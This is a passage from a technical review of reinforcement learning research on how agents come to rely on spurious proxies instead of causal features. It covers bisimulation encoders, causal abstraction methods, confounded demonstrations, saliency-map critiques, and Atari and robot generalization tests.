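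The theorem holds only for small policy updates. $D$ has to be less than $1/\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no action may become more than about 1% more likely in a single update. The clip range of 0.1 in Suau's PPO runs would correspond to $C = 1.1$, which satisfies the theorem only if $\gamma$ is below 0.91. The bound can also be very loose. It is about 200 with $\gamma = 0.99$, $D = 1.005$, episodes of 100 steps and a combined prediction error of 0.01.

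Another theorem implies that if the prediction errors are small enough, the encoder probably won't merge states whose values under the new policy differ by more than a chosen amount. This probability is over the states that the current policy visits, so the guarantee is weakest for rarely visited states like $s_3$.

### The pixel maze and the Atari games

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, modifies PPO, which discourages large policy changes by removing the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities beyond a set range. DeepSPI subtracts the prediction errors from the advantage inside PPO's objective, so that the same mechanism also restrains changes to the encoder. Adding the errors to the objective as a separate term would undermine PPO's restraint on the policy, because the policy acts on the encoder's output and changes whenever the encoder does.

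Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI in a maze that the agent sees as raw pixels. A special cell near the start sends the agent to the top branch with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to the bottom branch with probability $\varepsilon$. In either branch, the agent walks along a corridor of five cells and earns 1 for each step to the right. In the last cell, it can step right again for 1 more, or go up. Going up earns slightly more than 5 in the top branch but brings a large penalty in the bottom one. They set the penalty so that the reward for always going up averages about −5, which outweighs the 4 points from the corridor.

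PPO learned to represent the two final cells as the same state. With that representation, its best policy was always to go right, which gave a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to separate the two cells, went up only in the top branch, and got a return of about 8. PPO thus never made the harmful switch described in the example. It got stuck with a safe policy because a better one required distinguishing the two cells, which its representation didn't do even though they are in different places in the image and the image showed the full state.

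The maze comparison includes only these two algorithms, so it doesn't show which part of DeepSPI accounts for the difference in results. Predicting rewards might have been enough to separate the cells, even without the limit on policy changes.

The Atari experiments do include the missing comparison. Delgrange and colleagues trained agents on 57 games and added randomness by repeating the agent's previous action with probability 0.3 and by starting episodes after a period of inactivity. They compared DeepSPI with ordinary PPO and with DeepMDP, a method that adds the same prediction errors to PPO without restraining the changes they cause. DeepSPI had better overall scores than both and predicted transitions more accurately. A variant that trained its policy on imagined trajectories from the world model made progress in several games, but its median score was below the baselines'.

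The agents earned these scores in the kind of play they trained on. The scores don't show whether an agent has dropped a causal feature, since an agent can score well while relying on a proxy, as PPO did in the T-maze. So the Atari results support DeepSPI as a training method, but they don't show that its agents rely on the right features.

The mazes make reliance on a proxy easy to detect, but their designers built them to produce it. Each has few variables and a route on which the agent doesn't need one of them. Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings, and Suau draws no conclusions about complex or high-dimensional tasks. In a larger task, chance events might disturb the agent's routes often enough to prevent the problem, but many more features could serve as proxies. Experiments in small mazes can't show which effect would be stronger. The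 remedies may not scale up either. A buffer of 100,000 experiences holds every step of a run of that length but only a thousandth of a run of 100 million.

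## Benchmarks with planted distractors and confounders

Experimenters can't list every feature that an agent might mistake for a cause in a large task, but they can plant one. They usually add a feature to the agent's observations, train the agent, and then change the feature without changing the task. If performance falls, the agent had learned to depend on the planted feature.

Such a test shows different things depending on what the feature was connected to during training. A film of street traffic playing behind a simulated robot is a random distractor, because it has no connection to the robot or the reward. Given enough data, an agent gains nothing by using it. The film does harm by taking up room in the representation and, when data are scarce, by matching the reward by chance. A lamp that brightens as the robot raises its leg, however, predicts the reward as well as the leg does,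 so an agent can rely on it without losing reward until the link between lamp and leg changes.

Only the lamp creates a spurious correlation, so a method that learns to ignore the film may still follow the lamp.

### What different training objectives keep

Suppose that a camera image shows the leg, the film and the lamp. The main ways of training an encoder treat them differently.

| Training objective | Task set for the encoder | Film | Lamp |
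|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | redraw the image from its code | kept | kept, along with the leg |
| Reward prediction | predict the current reward | can go | can replace the leg |
| Bisimulation distance | separate states by their present and future rewards | can go | can replace the leg |
| Contrastive prediction | pick the true next observation from several candidates | kept where predictable | kept |
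| Sparse causal dynamics | find which variables the reward and each other variable depend on | can go | depends on how exactly it tracks the leg |

A reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, regardless of its importance to the task. A ball that covers 3 by 3 pixels takes up 0.13% of an 84 by 84 image, so an encoder with limited capacity reduces its error more by storing the background than by storing the ball. The advantage of reconstruction is that the learned representation doesn't depend on any particular reward. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes such representations as reusable and transferable, but prone to storing distracting details.

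Reward prediction, by contrast, can discard the film, but it can also discard anything that affects only later rewards, such as a velocity. Contrastive prediction keeps whatever helps identify the next observation, and the film helps a great deal because consecutive frames of street traffic look alike. Inverse dynamics, which predicts the agent's action, would drop the film but not necessarily the lamp. The agent controls the lamp through the leg, so changes in the lamp also help predict the action.

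If the lamp matches the leg exactly and there is only one training environment, none of these objectives can reliably select the leg. The data are the same as in the earlier example in which $w = s$ at every step.

### Deep bisimulation for control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the bisimulation metric into a training loss for camera images. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), takes two stored steps $i$ and $j$ and adjusts the encoder to reduce

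$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's output for step $i$, and the first term is the distance between the two outputs. $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next output as a normal distribution, and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for normal distributions. If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.7, the predicted distributions are 2 apart and $\gamma = 0.99$, then the two outputs should be $0.3 + 1.98 = 2.28$ apart. If the robot takes the same action from the same pose in front of two different films, the target distance is close to zero, so the encoder learns to ignore the films.

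This formula uses the actions the agent took, so the loss approximates a policy-relative distance like Castro's, which doesn't depend on what untried actions would do. The policy learns at the same time through soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour. Training SAC's value function also updates the encoder, so what the encoder keeps doesn't depend on the bisimulation loss alone.

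The experiments used the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated robots, with three kinds of background. A reconstruction-based method generally did best on plain backgrounds. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods began to decline, and DBC was clearly ahead with natural videos. An agent trained with the circles also worked on the videos without further training. An encoder trained on a walking task and then frozen worked well enough to train new policies to stand and run.

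A driving simulation had more realistic distractors. A car with five cameras had 1,000 time steps to drive as far as it could along a highway with 20 other vehicles. The results are averages over 100 episodes, measured after 100,000 training steps.

| Measure | SAC alone | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Average distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |

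DBC drove 45% further than SAC alone, but DeepMDP crashed less violently. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict rewards and the encoder's own next output. The driving ranking is less secure than the one from the robot tasks because it used three random seeds rather than ten.

Zhang and colleagues argue from the ancestor theorem that their representation is robust to spurious correlations. That argument requires the exact metric, which compares all states, including those in which the lamp doesn't match the leg. The encoder is trained only on sampled pairs, and in the experiments the circles and videos carried no information about the reward. The results are good evidence that DBC filters out irrelevant motion, but they don't show how it would handle a distractor that is correlated with reward, as the lamp is.

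Bisimulation methods also have trouble with sparse rewards. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* points out that rewards in many real tasks are mostly zero or hardly change. Before an agent finds any reward, an encoder that gives every image the same output has a bisimulation loss of exactly zero, because all three terms are zero. Training can drift towards this solution. With no reward differences, the target for each pair is $\gamma$ times the distance between the predicted next outputs. If that distance equals the distance between the current outputs, each full round of fitting multiplies distances by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, less than 1% of the original distance is left after 500 rounds. The agent may then lose the information it needs to find its first reward. Reconstruction doesn't have this problem, because the encoder can learn from images even when the agent has received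 no reward.

### Two environments and a rescaled copy

Zhang and colleagues introduced invariant causal prediction for block MDPs and ran three experiments with learned encoders. In the first, they trained on a simulated cheetah in two environments, each with one randomly chosen background colour, and tested on two new colours. Their method, which penalizes information that identifies the environment, predicted the cheetah's movements in the new environments better than a model fitted to the pooled data. The method worked poorly when trained in only one environment, as the theory predicts. Invariant risk minimization started with a much larger error that fell very slowly.

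The second experiment varied the camera angle. An expert policy with access to the cheetah's true joint positions generated examples of good behaviour, which the researchers filmed from two angles. The learner had to predict the expert's actions from a third angle. Its error grew during training with every method, but much more slowly with the researchers' own. Unlike a new background colour, a new angle changes how the legs look, so the learner can't just ignore it.

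Within an environment, the colour and the camera angle carried no information about reward, but the third experiment planted a feature that was correlated with it. The task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, and the agent received the state as a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the last number, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. They added noise to the original number but not to the copy. The agent also received a label for its environment.

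This is a trap because an agent given the label can predict the true value better from the copy than from the noisy version. Let $s$ be the true value, $x = s + \varepsilon$ the noisy version, and $c = ks$ the copy. If the published noise level of 0.01 is a variance, $\varepsilon$ is typically about 0.1, and an agent that relies on $x$ makes errors of that size. With the label, it can instead learn to use $c$ in the first environment and $c/2$ in the second, which recovers $s$ exactly. The copy has this advantage for any amount of noise, and more training data only make it clearer.

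At test time, $k = 3$, so if $s = 0.5$, the copy equals 1.5. The agent's error then depends on how it treats the unfamiliar environment.

| Rule | Estimate of $s$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Use $x$ | about 0.5 | about 0.1 |
| Use $c$, as in the first environment | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Use $c/2$, as in the second | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Extend the weights 1 and 0.5 in a straight line to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the label, the agent would need one rule for both environments. Take the linear rule $ax + bc$, let the two environments be equally common, and let $V$ and $\sigma^2$ be the variances of $s$ and the noise. Minimizing the average squared error gives

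$$a = \frac{0.1V}{0.1V + \sigma^2}, \qquad b = 0.6\,(1-a).$$

At test, ignoring the noise, the estimate is too large by $0.8(1-a)s$. With $V = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this error is 7% of $s$, because the disagreement between the environments puts most of the weight on $x$. With $V = 0.01$, where the signal is no larger than the noise, the error is 73% of $s$. Two environments therefore help much more when the agent can measure the cause well.

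Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary SAC failed the test even without noise. Even with perfect access to the cause, a model can fit the training data just as well with a rule that combines the cause and the copy. Suppose a linear model trains only in the second environment, where the copy is twice as large as the cause, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent then increases the copy's weight twice as fast. Training stops at $a = 0.2$ for the cause and $b = 0.4$ for the copy, which fits perfectly because $0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1$. When the copy becomes three times as large as the cause, the model's estimate is 40% too large.

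The paper's own method had a smaller gap between training and test performance than both invariant risk minimization and SAC trained on the pooled data. One likely reason is that the copied variable reveals which environment the data came from, since its values spread about twice as widely in the second environment, and the method penalizes such information. The result is encouraging but covers only one copied variable in one task. A small gap alone also doesn't show good control, because an agent that never balances the pole in training or testing has no gap.

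### Features that share one code

An encoder can also entangle a cause with its proxy. Suppose that every heavy block in training is red and every light one is blue. Let $s$ be $1$ for heavy and $-1$ for light, and let $w$ be $1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. An encoder that outputs the single number $(s+w)/2$ gives the right weight for every training block. But it outputs 0 for both a heavy blue block and a light red one, so a policy that receives only this number can't tell them apart, even after retraining.

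*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion et al., 2023) presents a method for separating features that are correlated in the training data. Earlier methods made the parts of the representation statistically independent, which can't work if the features themselves are correlated. For example, if colour matches weight for 90% of blocks, and heavy and light blocks are equally common, the two features share 0.53 bits of information, and an encoder can reduce this to zero only by distorting at least one of them. The new method penalizes only the dependence that remains once other information is held fixed, so the parts of the representation may stay correlated overall. In continuous control tasks, it improved both learning during training and performance when the correlation changed.

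Separate features are easier to repair than blended ones, but separating them doesn't determine which one the policy uses. For example, a policy with access to both weight and colour can still sort blocks by colour.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Wenhao Ding and co-authors, 2023) aims to make the policy itself robust to spurious correlations. In one example, a self-driving car meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because human activity, which the car doesn't observe, affects both. The paper defines a robust state-confounded MDP, in which a hidden variable like this links parts of the state and the variable's distribution can change. The agent looks for the policy with the best return under the worst distribution in an allowed set. Ding and co-authors report that their algorithm outperformed all the baselines in eight driving and manipulation tasks.

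If brightness indicates the traffic correctly on 95% of training drives and the car's traffic sensor is right on 90%, ordinary training favours brightness. Worst-case training favours the sensor if the set of allowed worlds includes one in which brightness is right only 5% of the time. Whoever chooses that set must use causal knowledge to decide that the link between brightness and traffic may change, while the link between traffic and collisions may not. A badly chosen set would either leave the agent relying on brightness or make it needlessly cautious.

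### Causal models of the dynamics

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the causal links between variables. They built on an earlier method, causal dynamics learning, which keeps every variable that the agent can affect, plus those that change what its actions do. A robot that has to lift one block would therefore track every movable block on the table. Their method, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), also learns which variables the reward depends on, and keeps only those and the variables that influence them, directly or indirectly.

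To decide whether the reward depends on variable $j$, CBM compares a prediction from all the variables with one that leaves $j$ out:

$$I_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(r \mid \text{all variables})}{p(r \mid \text{all variables except } j)}\right].$$

If $I_j$ exceeds a threshold, CBM counts the link as real. It tests the links between state variables in the same way. All tasks in an environment share the same dynamics model, so a new task requires only a new reward model.

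These tests are difficult with robots because contact changes motion abruptly, as when a block stays still until the gripper touches it. A network that predicts a single next state tends to smooth over such jumps, and its errors can look like causal links. CBM uses an implicit model, which scores possible next values and chooses the best one. In the comparison below, both models used the true links to the reward, so the differences come from the dynamics alone.

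| Accuracy | Direct prediction | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links, block environment | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Variables to keep, lifting a block | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Variables to keep, stacking blocks | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Causal links, tool environment | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Variables to keep, tool task | 80.0% | 98.8% |

Raising the accuracy of the links by three percentage points improved the accuracy of the abstraction by 19 to 43 points. The effect is so large because one false link from an irrelevant variable to a relevant one turns the irrelevant variable and all its ancestors into ancestors of the relevant one.

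Wang and colleagues planted 40 distractors in each task. Twenty were random numbers, and the other 20 were random combinations of the agent's own actions, which could correlate with reward through the policy. In three of the five tasks, CBM learned about as fast as an agent given the minimal set of variables, and it was among the fastest methods in all five. After training on the lifting and stacking tasks, they replaced every irrelevant variable with fresh noise. CBM and the agent given the minimal set kept roughly the same success rates. The agent that kept every controllable variable did worse, since some of its inputs now took values that had not appeared in training.

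This is stronger evidence than a change of background, because the irrelevant variables included objects the robot had moved around during training. But none of these variables was designed to be a good proxy for a cause, and CBM's test can fail when one is. Suppose the reward depends on $s$, and the state contains both $s$ and an exact copy $w$. Leaving out either one doesn't change the prediction, so $I_j$ is zero for both and CBM would discard the cause along with the copy. In the pole experiment, the agent sees a noisy $x$ and a clean copy $c$. Leaving out $c$ makes the prediction worse but leaving out $x$ doesn't, so in a single environment the test would keep the copy.

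These failures are consistent with the theory behind CBM, which assumes that the true state variables are available and not perfectly redundant, but they limit what we can conclude from success with independent distractors. The method also needs a list of variables to start from, and Wang and colleagues leave its extension to images for future work.

### Learning from a demonstrator who sees more

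An experimenter can also introduce confounding by hiding a cause from the learner. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recorded skilled agents playing twelve Atari games, then trained new agents on the recordings with part of each screen masked. In Pong, the mask covered the opponent's paddle and the score, so the demonstrator was reacting to information that the learner didn't have.

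Hypothetical scoring probabilities illustrate the effect on the data. Suppose the opponent is in a corner as often as in the centre.

| Shot | Opponent in a corner | Opponent in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| To the centre | 80% | 10% |
| To a corner | 50% | 60% |

The demonstrator shoots wherever it is more likely to score, so its shots to the centre succeed 80% of the time and its shots to a corner 60%. A learner that doesn't observe the opponent estimates that the centre is the better target. But always shooting to the centre scores 45% of the time, while always shooting to a corner scores 55%. The comparison is distorted, as in the hospital records, because the hidden opponent affects both where the demonstrator shoots and whether it scores.

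Li and colleagues replace the usual value estimate with a lower bound. Let $P(a \mid s)$ be how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ when the visible state is $s$, and let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest possible reward. The bound is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde R(s,a) + \gamma\, \tilde{\mathbb{E}}\big[\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\big]\Big) + \big(1 - P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big),$$

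where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$ are averages from the recordings. The first part uses what happened when the demonstrator took the action. The second assumes the worst for the occasions on which it chose something else, since the hidden information might have been the reason. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a network towards this bound.

The Pong example can be treated as a single decision with a reward of 1 for scoring and 0 for missing. The demonstrator shoots to the centre half the time, so the bound is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for the centre and $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ for a corner. Both are below the true values of 0.45 and 0.55 respectively, as lower bounds should be. But the learner still chooses the centre, which is the worse shot. The bound prevents overestimation and guarantees a minimum return, but it doesn't ensure that the learner finds the best action.

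Causal-DQN did very well in the games themselves. Li and colleagues scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1, and averaged them over five seeds.

| Agent | Average scaled score |
|---|---|
| DQN, playing the masked game itself | 0.13 |
| DQN, trained on the recordings | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory, trained on the recordings | 0.09 |
| Causal-DQN, trained on the recordings | 1.04 |

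Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, despite the mask. In Pong it won by 21.0 points on average, while ordinary DQN lost by 20.8 whether it learned from recordings or from its own play.

The DQN agent that learned by playing the masked game had no confounded data, so confounding can't explain its low score. Li and colleagues stopped all training after a million steps, or about 50,000 updates at one per 20 steps. They note that this agent usually started to improve after three million steps. Part of the difference in scores is therefore due to learning speed, and access to expert play probably accounts for some of it.

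Ordinary DQN failed with the same expert recordings, but the confounder is not the only possible explanation. Algorithms that learn only from recordings tend to overestimate the value of actions that rarely appear in them, even when nothing is hidden. Causal-DQN assumes the worst about every action the demonstrator didn't take, which also corrects this error and keeps the learner close to expert behaviour. The main comparison doesn't include an agent that simply imitates the demonstrator or a standard algorithm that is cautious about rare actions. The scores therefore show that Causal-DQN can learn from masked recordings, but not how much of its advantage comes from handling the confounder.

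### How small a representation should be

Removing a proxy makes a representation smaller, and studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about whether smaller is better. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue on theoretical grounds that it often is. Their example is a version of the game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. The agent moves in four directions and learns only whether it is getting warmer or colder. It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and then has to find the goal from much further away. An agent that memorizes positions would fail at those distances, but eight abstract states, one for each direction of travel, are enough for nearly optimal play at any distance.

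They bound the loss in the new task by a sum of errors. Merging too many situations prevents the agent from representing a good policy, while merging too few leaves it with abstract states that it never visited in training. For $n$ abstract states and $T$ training steps, the second effect contributes

$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}.$$

This is the expected share of test time spent in unfamiliar abstract states if the visit frequencies in training and testing are independent random draws. Each step of the game has eight possible combinations of action and feedback. With 1,000 training steps, an agent that remembers one step has $n = 8$, and the share is 0.7%. If it treats every four-step history as a separate state, $n = 4{,}096$ and the share is 80%. Real training and test tasks are usually more alike than independent draws, so this estimate is pessimistic.

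Mustakim and Lehnert say their analysis suggests that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalizing to more complex tasks. An upper bound can't establish that, because an agent with a large representation may do much better than the bound. Size alone also doesn't favour causes over proxies, as the encoders that read only $s$ or only the wall colour $w$ showed. The loss from repainting the walls appears in a separate term of the bound. That term covers differences between the training and test versions of the abstract problem, and it doesn't shrink with $n$.

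Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) report opposing evidence in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*. They generated random causal graphs with ten variables per time step and effects delayed by up to five or ten steps. From each graph, they calculated a minimal set of past variables that preserves the Markov property and the optimal actions. They then trained one network on this set and another on the full window of recent observations, which holds up to 110 variables. The network trained on the minimal set did worse in three of the four settings.

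The paper's explanation is that redundant variables help a network estimate values from limited data. The network with the minimal set overfitted to its early experience, as shown by the growing gap between its training and test losses. A method that starts with every variable and learns which to drop did better than both. It did better still when it always kept the minimal set and could add to it. On two Atari games, where the causal graph is unknown, a version of this method scored 26% and 35% higher than a strong baseline, although the reported uncertainty for the 26% improvement was larger than the improvement itself.

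This seems to conflict with the robot experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which agents with the smallest correct set of variables learned fastest. But the 40 distractors planted in those experiments held no useful information about the task, so removing them could only help, whereas the extra variables in the random graphs were real past observations, many of them related to the variables that mattered.

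Xu and colleagues also tested their agents differently, under the same causal relations as in training, so redundant variables stayed as reliable as before. Averaging two measurements of the same quantity, each with an independent error of about 0.1, reduces the error to about 0.07, so an agent does better with both than with either alone. But tripling one of the measurements, as in the pole experiment, makes the average twice the true value.

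## Tests of what trained game-playing agents rely on

Ordinary games contain timers, scenery and opponents that correlate with reward, though nobody added them as a test. Researchers have to examine an agent after training to find out whether it uses them. The main studies date from 2017 to 2024 and used small networks, each trained from scratch on a single game or simulated robot. They show how researchers found the problem but provide little evidence about current systems.

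| Method | What the researcher does | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | blurs or masks parts of an image and measures how much the agent's output changes | which pixels affect the output in that image |
| Changed game element | moves, hides or alters one object and lets the agent play | whether behaviour depends on that object |
| Unfamiliar starting state | starts the agent somewhere it would not normally get to | whether the agent copes off its usual paths |

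A saliency map shows which pixels matter to an agent but not why. Starting the game from an unfamiliar state changes many features at once, so a failure doesn't show which feature caused it. Researchers can identify the responsible feature by changing only that feature, but they have to think of it first.

All three methods measure only the agent's output, so they can't show whether the representation lacks an ignored feature or the policy just doesn't use it. One way to tell is to train a small model, called a probe, to read the feature from the network's internal activity. The probe has to be tested in states where the proxy and the cause disagree, because otherwise it can succeed by reading the proxy. Another way is to freeze the encoder, retrain only the later layers on such states, and see whether performance recovers.

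### The case against relying on saliency maps

Saliency maps can expose a shortcut whose location is already known. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained networks to copy an expert player and wrote the expert's most likely action into a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. Control networks received random hints. In all three games tested, the maps clearly differed between the networks given the expert's action and the controls.

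Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps when they don't already know what an agent relies on. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited saliency as evidence. Forty of these offered an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental support. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

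Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game state in a reimplementation of Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The first explanation, suggested by saliency maps on which the tunnel lights up, was that agents aim at it. When the researchers mirrored the bricks or shifted them sideways, the saliency did not move with the tunnel. The second explanation was that an agent playing Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, watches for nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

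The third test concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way as before.

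The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered. The agent seems to have used the score display to track its progress, which works if every game unfolds the same way. But the map looked the same whether the agent was playing well or dying, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses. They also point out that blurring a patch of pixels produces images the game could never display, and a network's response to those images may not mean much. Their experiments used one type of agent and two games, so they show that explanations inferred from saliency maps can be wrong but don't establish how often this happens.

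The score test also doesn't show whether the Amidar agent's network still encoded the positions of the enemies that killed the agent. Running a probe for those positions while the displayed score was wrong would show whether it did.

### Timers and clouds in Sonic

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) starts with saliency maps for agents playing Sonic the Hedgehog, then moves on to experiments. The agents earned reward for moving right. The researchers trained them on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as the character advances, so they indicate how far the character has progressed through a familiar level. Song and colleagues call the resulting failure observational overfitting, in which the agent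 fits details of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works.

In one experiment, an agent shown only the scoreboard still learned to earn a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the threshold to which the ordinary agents were trained. In another, a black rectangle covered the scoreboard during training. The average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs.

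The first result shows that an agent can play the training levels using only the scoreboard, but an agent that sees the whole screen might not use it. The second shows that having the scoreboard visible during training does some harm. It accounts for only a small part of the gap between training and test rewards, because most of the gap remained when the scoreboard was covered. The evidence about clouds is weaker because it consists only of saliency. Changing the clock shown to a trained agent would directly test whether the agent relies on it, as swapping the signal did in the T-maze.

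To study the effect under control, Song and colleagues built observations from two parts:

$$\text{observation} = \big(f(s),\; g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $f$ is the same in every level, and $g_\theta$ is different in each level $\theta$. Both parts contain the whole state, so an agent can play a single level using either one, but only $f$ carries over to new levels. In the linear version, $f$ produced 100 numbers and $g_\theta$ produced 1,000.

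A simplified case shows how much extra levels help. Let the state be one number $s$ and the right action be $ps$. The agent sees $s$ itself and a long list of numbers $ws$, where $w$ is a random vector of length 1 that differs between levels. Its action is $k_c s + k \cdot ws$. As with the copied variable in the pole task, gradient descent from zero spreads the weight over both parts. With $m$ training levels whose lists are unrelated, it stops at

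$$k_c = \frac{m}{m+1}\,p,$$

so in a new level, where the list is nearly unrelated to the old ones, the agent acts at about half the right strength after training on one level and 91% after training on ten.

The gap between training and test performance grew as Song and colleagues lengthened the level-specific part, and shrank when they added layers or widened the network. When they showed three image networks only the level-specific part, the larger networks memorized fewer levels. The smallest could learn 30 levels but not 50, the middle one 2 but not 5, and the largest not even 2. The largest also generalized best in the ordinary tests. A network's design can therefore affect which of two equally good features it uses, a possibility that the theory of a single environment left open.

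The agent in this set-up always receives the causal part of the observation, so any information missing from its representation was lost inside the network. In the simplified case, the agent uses that part but gives it too little weight.

### Memorized action sequences in Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, each game always began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it without using the screen images.

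*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which records every history it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action in search of a better one. Under an earlier evaluation protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues used sticky actions to disrupt memorized action sequences. At each time step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. A memorized sequence with 20 changes of action then has only a 0.3% chance of making every change on time, since $0.75^{20} \approx 0.003$. They trained agents for 50 million frames and compared average scores over the last 100 episodes.

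| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed and DQN's hardly changed. Each agent tested with sticky actions had also trained with them, so the comparison shows that DQN can learn without determinism, but not whether it relies on memorized sequences when trained in a deterministic game. To test that, we would have to train DQN in the deterministic game and add sticky actions afterwards. Machado and colleagues reproduce a result of this kind for a different method, in which agents trained without randomness did much worse once mild randomness was added.

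Random starting states are a weaker safeguard against memorization than sticky actions. Waiting a random number of frames before play begins defeats the simplest memorized sequence, but everything after that is still deterministic, and algorithms like the Brute still do well. In Q\*bert, a random action can send the character off the edge of a pyramid, whereas with sticky actions the agent can cancel a dangerous move in time. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for reinforcement learning research, made sticky actions the default. It reports that they usually lower the scores of DQN and a stronger variant, Rainbow, but preserve their ranking.

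The Brute abstracts too little, unlike the T-maze agent that forgot the signal, which abstracted too much. It treats each complete history as a separate state, so its representation includes every observation and isn't missing a causal feature. But after one delayed action, its history may match nothing it has stored, even if the screen looks almost the same as before. Sticky actions disrupt only the timing of the agent's moves, so they don't remove a correlation that holds whatever the agent does, such as one between the ball in Pong and a paddle that always tracks it.

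### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started agents in the middle of other agents' successful runs. They used four simulated robots that have to move without falling over: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 in all, and selected states from each agent's best runs. Agents could nearly always carry on from their own states. The table gives the percentage of failures when another agent trained by the same algorithm took over.

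| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, another's states | PPO, own states | PPO, another's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The robot, the physics and the task were the same in both conditions, so the comparison directly measures out-of-trajectory generalization. Lan and colleagues observed that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that took over from another first had to move the robot from the other agent's posture into its own. Agents trained against small disturbances of their observations still failed in 77% of humanoid states taken from other agents trained the same way.

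Suau and colleagues interpret these failures as policy confounding, as they do the Sonic timer and the memorized Atari sequences. Under a fixed policy, the agent's posture, the clock or its previous actions can each reveal its state. This interpretation is plausible, but an agent can also fail in a strange posture without relying on any proxy. It might observe every joint correctly but never have learned which movement prevents a fall from that posture. The test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a new posture changes nearly all the joints at once and the joints do affect what happens next.

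In humanoid states taken from other SAC agents, the value network's estimates averaged 103 where the agent went on to fall and 305 where it succeeded, compared with 590 in the agent's own states. The value network therefore encoded information that distinguished these states. A probe on the policy network would show whether it contained the same information.

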